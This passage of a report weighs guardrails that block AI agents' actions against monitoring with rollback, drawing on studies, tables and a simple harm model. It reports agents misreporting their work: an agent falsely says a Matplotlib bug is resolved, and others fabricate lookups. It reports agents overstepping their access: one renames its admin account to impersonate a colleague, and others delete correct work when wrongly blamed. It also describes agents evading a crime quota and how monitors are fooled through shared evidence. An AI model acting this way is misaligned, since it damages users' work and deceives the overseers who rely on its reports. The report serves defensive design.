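One of the six systems, YoloFS, resembles monitoring because it lets each command run on a staging copy of the files and shows the agent a summary of the changes. But YoloFS leaves the agent, and eventually a person, to judge the changes, whereas Caper uses an independent model. YoloFS also ran in a different harness from most of the others. The comparison is therefore better evidence about who should review an action's effects than about when they should be reviewed.

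Caper combines features of a monitor and a guardrail. It checks what a command has done, but lets nothing become permanent without approval. This works only while every effect stays inside the container, so Wu and colleagues disabled network access. A command meant to change a live database would need some other protection.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, but in a simulated town. Ten agents running a Grok model could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In a preregistered study, the researchers either blocked these four crimes or punished an agent after someone reported and proved that it had committed one.

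| Condition | Crimes in five runs |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Punishment, with proof as uncertain as in human policing | 267 |
| Punishment, with certain proof from a signed log | 260 |
| Blocking | 0 |

The block covered every tool for committing a crime, so a count of zero was close to inevitable. The punishment arms were also weak, because agents had to visit a police station to report a crime and rarely did. In a later study, agents could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. Even then, a punished agent's next crime typically came within an hour of simulated time. One agent, with instructions in its profile to create conflict, committed 86 percent of the crimes.

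Punishment didn't change that agent's instructions, so there was little reason for its behaviour to change. A monitor that only records a coding agent's violations would have the same weakness. But the study didn't test a monitor that repairs the damage, which would be a more serious alternative to blocking. The researchers also work for the company behind the blocking system, though they published all their runs.

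Other experiments have tested only guardrails or only monitoring, or tested the two separately. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tests detection before and after execution, but on different benchmarks, so its scores don't show which works better. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents without a guardrail made unsafe tool calls in 10.6 percent of runs. A check before each call reduced that rate significantly, and task completion stayed at about 71 percent, but the experiment did not test review afterwards.

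*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. In one task, a manager blames a correct security certificate setting, and the agent deletes it despite recognising that this would take down the secure site. Such accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60 percent of runs, depending on the model. A gate in the harness cut the harm by 74 percent, but it relied on signals supplied by the benchmark, and a team would have to build its own detector for them.

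Together these trials show that blocking can greatly reduce harm compared with doing nothing, but not how it compares with competent monitoring and repair at the same cost.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Another approach is to start with failures and work out which control could have caught each one. Wang, Wen and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most were not from coding agents, since 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents answer research questions, often by browsing the web. The other 7 came from a collection that includes programming systems.

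Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and which controls could have both detected and acted on it. The researchers report no measure of agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step people had marked as decisive in the Who&When runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59 percent of cases. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

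| Stage at which the error entered | Runs |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a step | 34 |
| Planning | 24 |
| Receiving the task | 13 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking work | 9 |
| Recovering from an earlier problem | 4 |
| Finishing | 1 |

In 71 runs, the error first affected the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page had shown. In 42 percent of errors, the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. Another 26 percent were fabrications, such as the result of a lookup that never happened. In the Who&When runs, the median error came 18 percent of the way through.

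In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances in a list of gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs. Agents often responded with a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

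That last result follows largely from the choice of runs, so it is weaker evidence against monitoring than it appears. The researchers studied only failed runs, and in each one they traced an error whose effects lasted until the end. This excluded any error that an agent had noticed and fully repaired. For the same reason, the 88 percent figure probably overstates how often agents ignore evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' data on coding agents, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs.

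The table shows how often each of the main controls could have reached the error, and how often it was the most direct remedy.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract that fixes goals and limits at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
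| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Record of where each fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Policy that blocks forbidden actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 1% | 0 runs |

The judge's better performance isn't evidence for either guardrails or monitoring, because a judge is a guardrail if the harness waits for its verdict and a monitor if it doesn't.

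A policy that blocks forbidden actions was the most direct remedy in only 3 of the 95 runs. But in 92 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was very little dangerous activity to block and little external damage to undo. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but only after something else had detected the error. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it. These are judgements about recorded runs, as nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

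The researchers also found failures that a guardrail had caused. They searched the text of every Who&When run and found that in 26 of the 58 runs (45 percent) of one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter had rejected the orchestrator's request, but the collection's labels blamed 21 of the 25 failures on another agent. The tasks were ordinary research questions, so many of the rejections were probably mistakes, and a fair trial would have to count those mistakes against the guardrail.

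### A simple model of harm

The choice between blocking and monitoring depends on three quantities. Let $b$ be the share of harmful actions that a guardrail blocks, $r$ the share that a monitor detects, and $u$ the share of detected damage that the team can undo. If every harmful action does the same amount of damage, then

$$\text{harm left by blocking} = 1-b \qquad\qquad \text{harm left by monitoring} = 1-ru$$

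As an illustration, suppose the guardrail and the monitor each recognise 80 percent of harmful actions, so $b = r = 0.8$. Blocking leaves 20 percent of the harm. If the team can undo only 30 percent of the damage it detects, monitoring removes 24 percent of the harm and leaves 76 percent. If the team can undo 95 percent, monitoring leaves 24 percent, which is nearly as good as blocking.

Monitoring leaves less harm than guardrails only when $ru > b$. Because $u$ can't exceed 1, the monitor must recognise a larger share of harmful actions than the guardrail does. It may well do so, since it has access to an action's effects and the rest of the run. With $r = u = 0.95$, monitoring would leave about 10 percent of the harm.

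False blocks can change how the controls rank. Suppose agents make 10,000 tool calls, and 10 of them are harmful. Each harmful call would set work back 20 hours, for a total of 200 hours. Each false block takes up 15 minutes, and each false alarm from the monitor takes up 10 minutes. The table gives the total time lost when each control wrongly flags 0.4 or 2 percent of harmless calls.

| Control | Harm left | Total with 0.4% wrongly flagged | Total with 2% wrongly flagged |
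|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, $b = 0.8$ | 40 hours | 50 hours | 90 hours |
| Monitoring, $r = 0.8$, $u = 0.3$ | 152 hours | 159 hours | 185 hours |
| Monitoring, $r = 0.8$, $u = 0.95$ | 48 hours | 55 hours | 81 hours |

Blocking does the least overall harm at the lower error rate. At the higher rate, monitoring with good recovery does less harm than blocking, because a false alarm is less harmful here than a false block. Monitoring would lose that advantage if every alarm also stopped the agent.

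The model leaves out what an agent does after a block. If the agent retried a quarter of the blocked actions in a form the guardrail missed, blocking would leave 40 percent of the harm instead of 20 percent. Something like this happened in one run of the simulated town, where the agents had a quota of permitted crimes. Once they had used up their quota for intimidation, they started punching each other.

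The model also uses a fixed $u$, but in practice $u$ falls as detection takes longer and differs greatly between actions. A team should therefore estimate it separately for each type of action, such as editing a local file or messaging a customer.

### Matching controls to failures

Different failures have very different values of $b$, $r$ and $u$, so a single answer for all of them would be misleading.

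| Failure | Before the action takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | Limit credentials, require approval, or try the command in a snapshot | Restore a backup the agent can't reach |
| Scope violation | Block changes outside the permitted files and services | Compare the changes with the request |
| False completion report | Refuse to accept the work until the required checks have run | Rerun the checks from a clean copy |
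| Misread intent | Ask a question or show the user a plan | Let the user review the result and revert it |
| Wrong assumption | Check the assumption before building on it | Have an independent reviewer look for contrary evidence |

Prevention has the clearest advantage with destructive commands that affect live systems, because $u$ may be close to zero. It also suits scope violations if the team can write down the boundary. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against changing the user directory would have stopped the renaming, whereas restoring the agent's own state afterward would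 not have undone it. A limit on repeated waiting would have ended the run sooner.

When an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, checking the finished work is usually early enough, provided the check runs before anyone relies on the report. In another of their cases, the coding system HyperAgent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. One of its agents ran a test that opened an interactive window and printed only a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem "has been resolved", but ended with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent took this as a successful test and finished the task. A harness could have prevented the task from finishing without a record of a real test.

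Guardrails are much less useful when an agent misreads the user's intent, because each tool call may look legitimate. If the agent notices the request is ambiguous, it can ask the user to clarify. If it doesn't notice, the user is the person most likely to recognise the mistake, but often only after seeing the result.

Wrong assumptions are the hardest class of failure to assign to either guardrails or monitoring. A harness can verify a simple assumption, such as which directory the agent is in, before the agent acts on it. It can't verify every assumption in a long run, and Mao and colleagues deliberately kept the agent from accessing the facts that would have settled the accusation. In that situation, the agent should leave its work unchanged and ask for evidence. A gate can enforce this for actions that are hard to reverse.

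### The case for prevention

A team can't undo damage it hasn't noticed, and agents' mistakes are often silent. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this with 640 edits to Python files, defining the correct result of each edit in advance. When a file had shifted by a single line, 99.1 percent of the edits that identified their target by line number changed the wrong lines without producing an error. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced, and required an exact match, never silently changed the wrong lines. If the quoted code didn't match, the edit failed visibly and the agent could try again.

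Althoubi then built a tool that refuses any edit whose location is uncertain. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it also refused some valid edits. This is a strong argument for prevention, because a refused edit can be retried, while a silent error may go unnoticed for weeks. But the tool checks only whether an edit is made in the intended place, not whether the edit is a good idea.

A similar check caught 95.8 percent of invalid shell commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of valid ones. This result matters less because many invalid commands would have produced an error message anyway.

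Even when someone notices the damage, repairing it may be harder than doing the task. In the test set of *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery by tool-using agents, the agents completed 83.5 percent of the ordinary runs but recovered in only 39.0 percent of the matched runs that required recovery. An attempted repair can also make things worse, for example by charging a customer twice. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that when agents in *UndoBench* lost the confirmation of an action and simply retried it, they duplicated its effect in 53 percent of trials.

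Many systems can't undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could reverse an effect on an outside service.

### The case for monitoring with rollback

The main argument against checking an action before it runs is that the check has to rely on a prediction of what the action will do. Wu and colleagues found that approvers that read only text tended to block both dangerous commands and safe commands with identical text. Tuning can't fix this, because the text doesn't distinguish the two. The approver needs to see the command's effects, which requires letting it run somewhere.

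*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes letting agents act first and ask the user afterwards, points out that a container limits what an agent can reach but doesn't ensure that the final state is what the user wanted. For actions that can't be undone, the paper proposes limiting the agent's access according to how much risk the user accepts. A user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address, for example, but not let the agent deal with a bank.

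Undoing an agent's changes can be fast if the system is designed for it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions and holds back their outside effects until a check passes. The median rollback took about 4 milliseconds in 15 trials. Asking for approval of every transaction added 5.8 seconds to the average task, an increase of 22.7 percent.

This approach is most convincing for work on local files, where the team can restore almost everything and wrongly blocked actions are a bigger nuisance than the damage. Most of the damage in Tang and colleagues' chat logs was easy to reverse. Monitoring can also reveal failures that nobody anticipated, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, whereas people designing a guardrail need at least a general idea of what to prevent.

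The two sides overlap, because both *Cordon* and Caper depend on holding effects back until a check is complete. A team that can do this gets the evidence of monitoring without the permanent damage. It has to choose between guardrails and monitoring only for effects it can't delay, such as a request that an outside service carries out at once.

### Using several layers

Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that each requirement should be assigned to the layer that can best enforce it. The first layer sets goals and assigns responsibility for them. The second is the system's design, including the tools and credentials an agent receives. The third consists of checks that can intervene while the agent works, and the fourth of logs, audits and incident reviews.

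A requirement suits the third layer if the harness can see the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear, and later review would come too late. It suits the fourth if people have to weigh the context or can easily correct a mistake. Koch illustrates this with an agent that buys supplies for a company:

| Requirement | Where Koch would enforce it |
|---|---|
| Order only from approved vendors | A restricted vendor directory, and a check before each order |
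| Get human approval above €5,000 | A check before each order |
| Use only the systems needed for purchasing | Limited credentials, and checks on particular actions |
| Rank suppliers fairly | The design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Make every change traceable | Logging during the run, and review afterwards |

Koch also argues that live checks usually can't make up for giving an agent far too much access. The PocketOS deletion fits this argument well. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss even if every other control had failed. An approval step could have protected a team whose agent needed that permission. Koch's paper proposes a method without testing it, so it gives good reasons for layering controls but doesn't estimate how much harm they prevent.

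The model above can give a rough idea. If a monitor reviews whatever gets past a guardrail, then

$$\text{harm left by both} = (1-b)(1-r'u)$$

where $r'$ is the share of the guardrail's misses that the monitor detects. With $b = r' = 0.8$ and $u = 0.95$, again purely as an illustration, the two layers leave about 5 percent of the harm, compared with 20 percent for the guardrail alone. But $r'$ may be much lower if both checks read the same text. If it is only 0.4, the two layers leave about 12 percent.

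A team can't judge how much a monitor would add to a guardrail from the monitor's overall accuracy, so it has to test the monitor on actions the guardrail missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best equally safe voting rule blocked 7.4 percent. For a coding agent, a hook could check the command while the monitor compares the changed files with the user's request.
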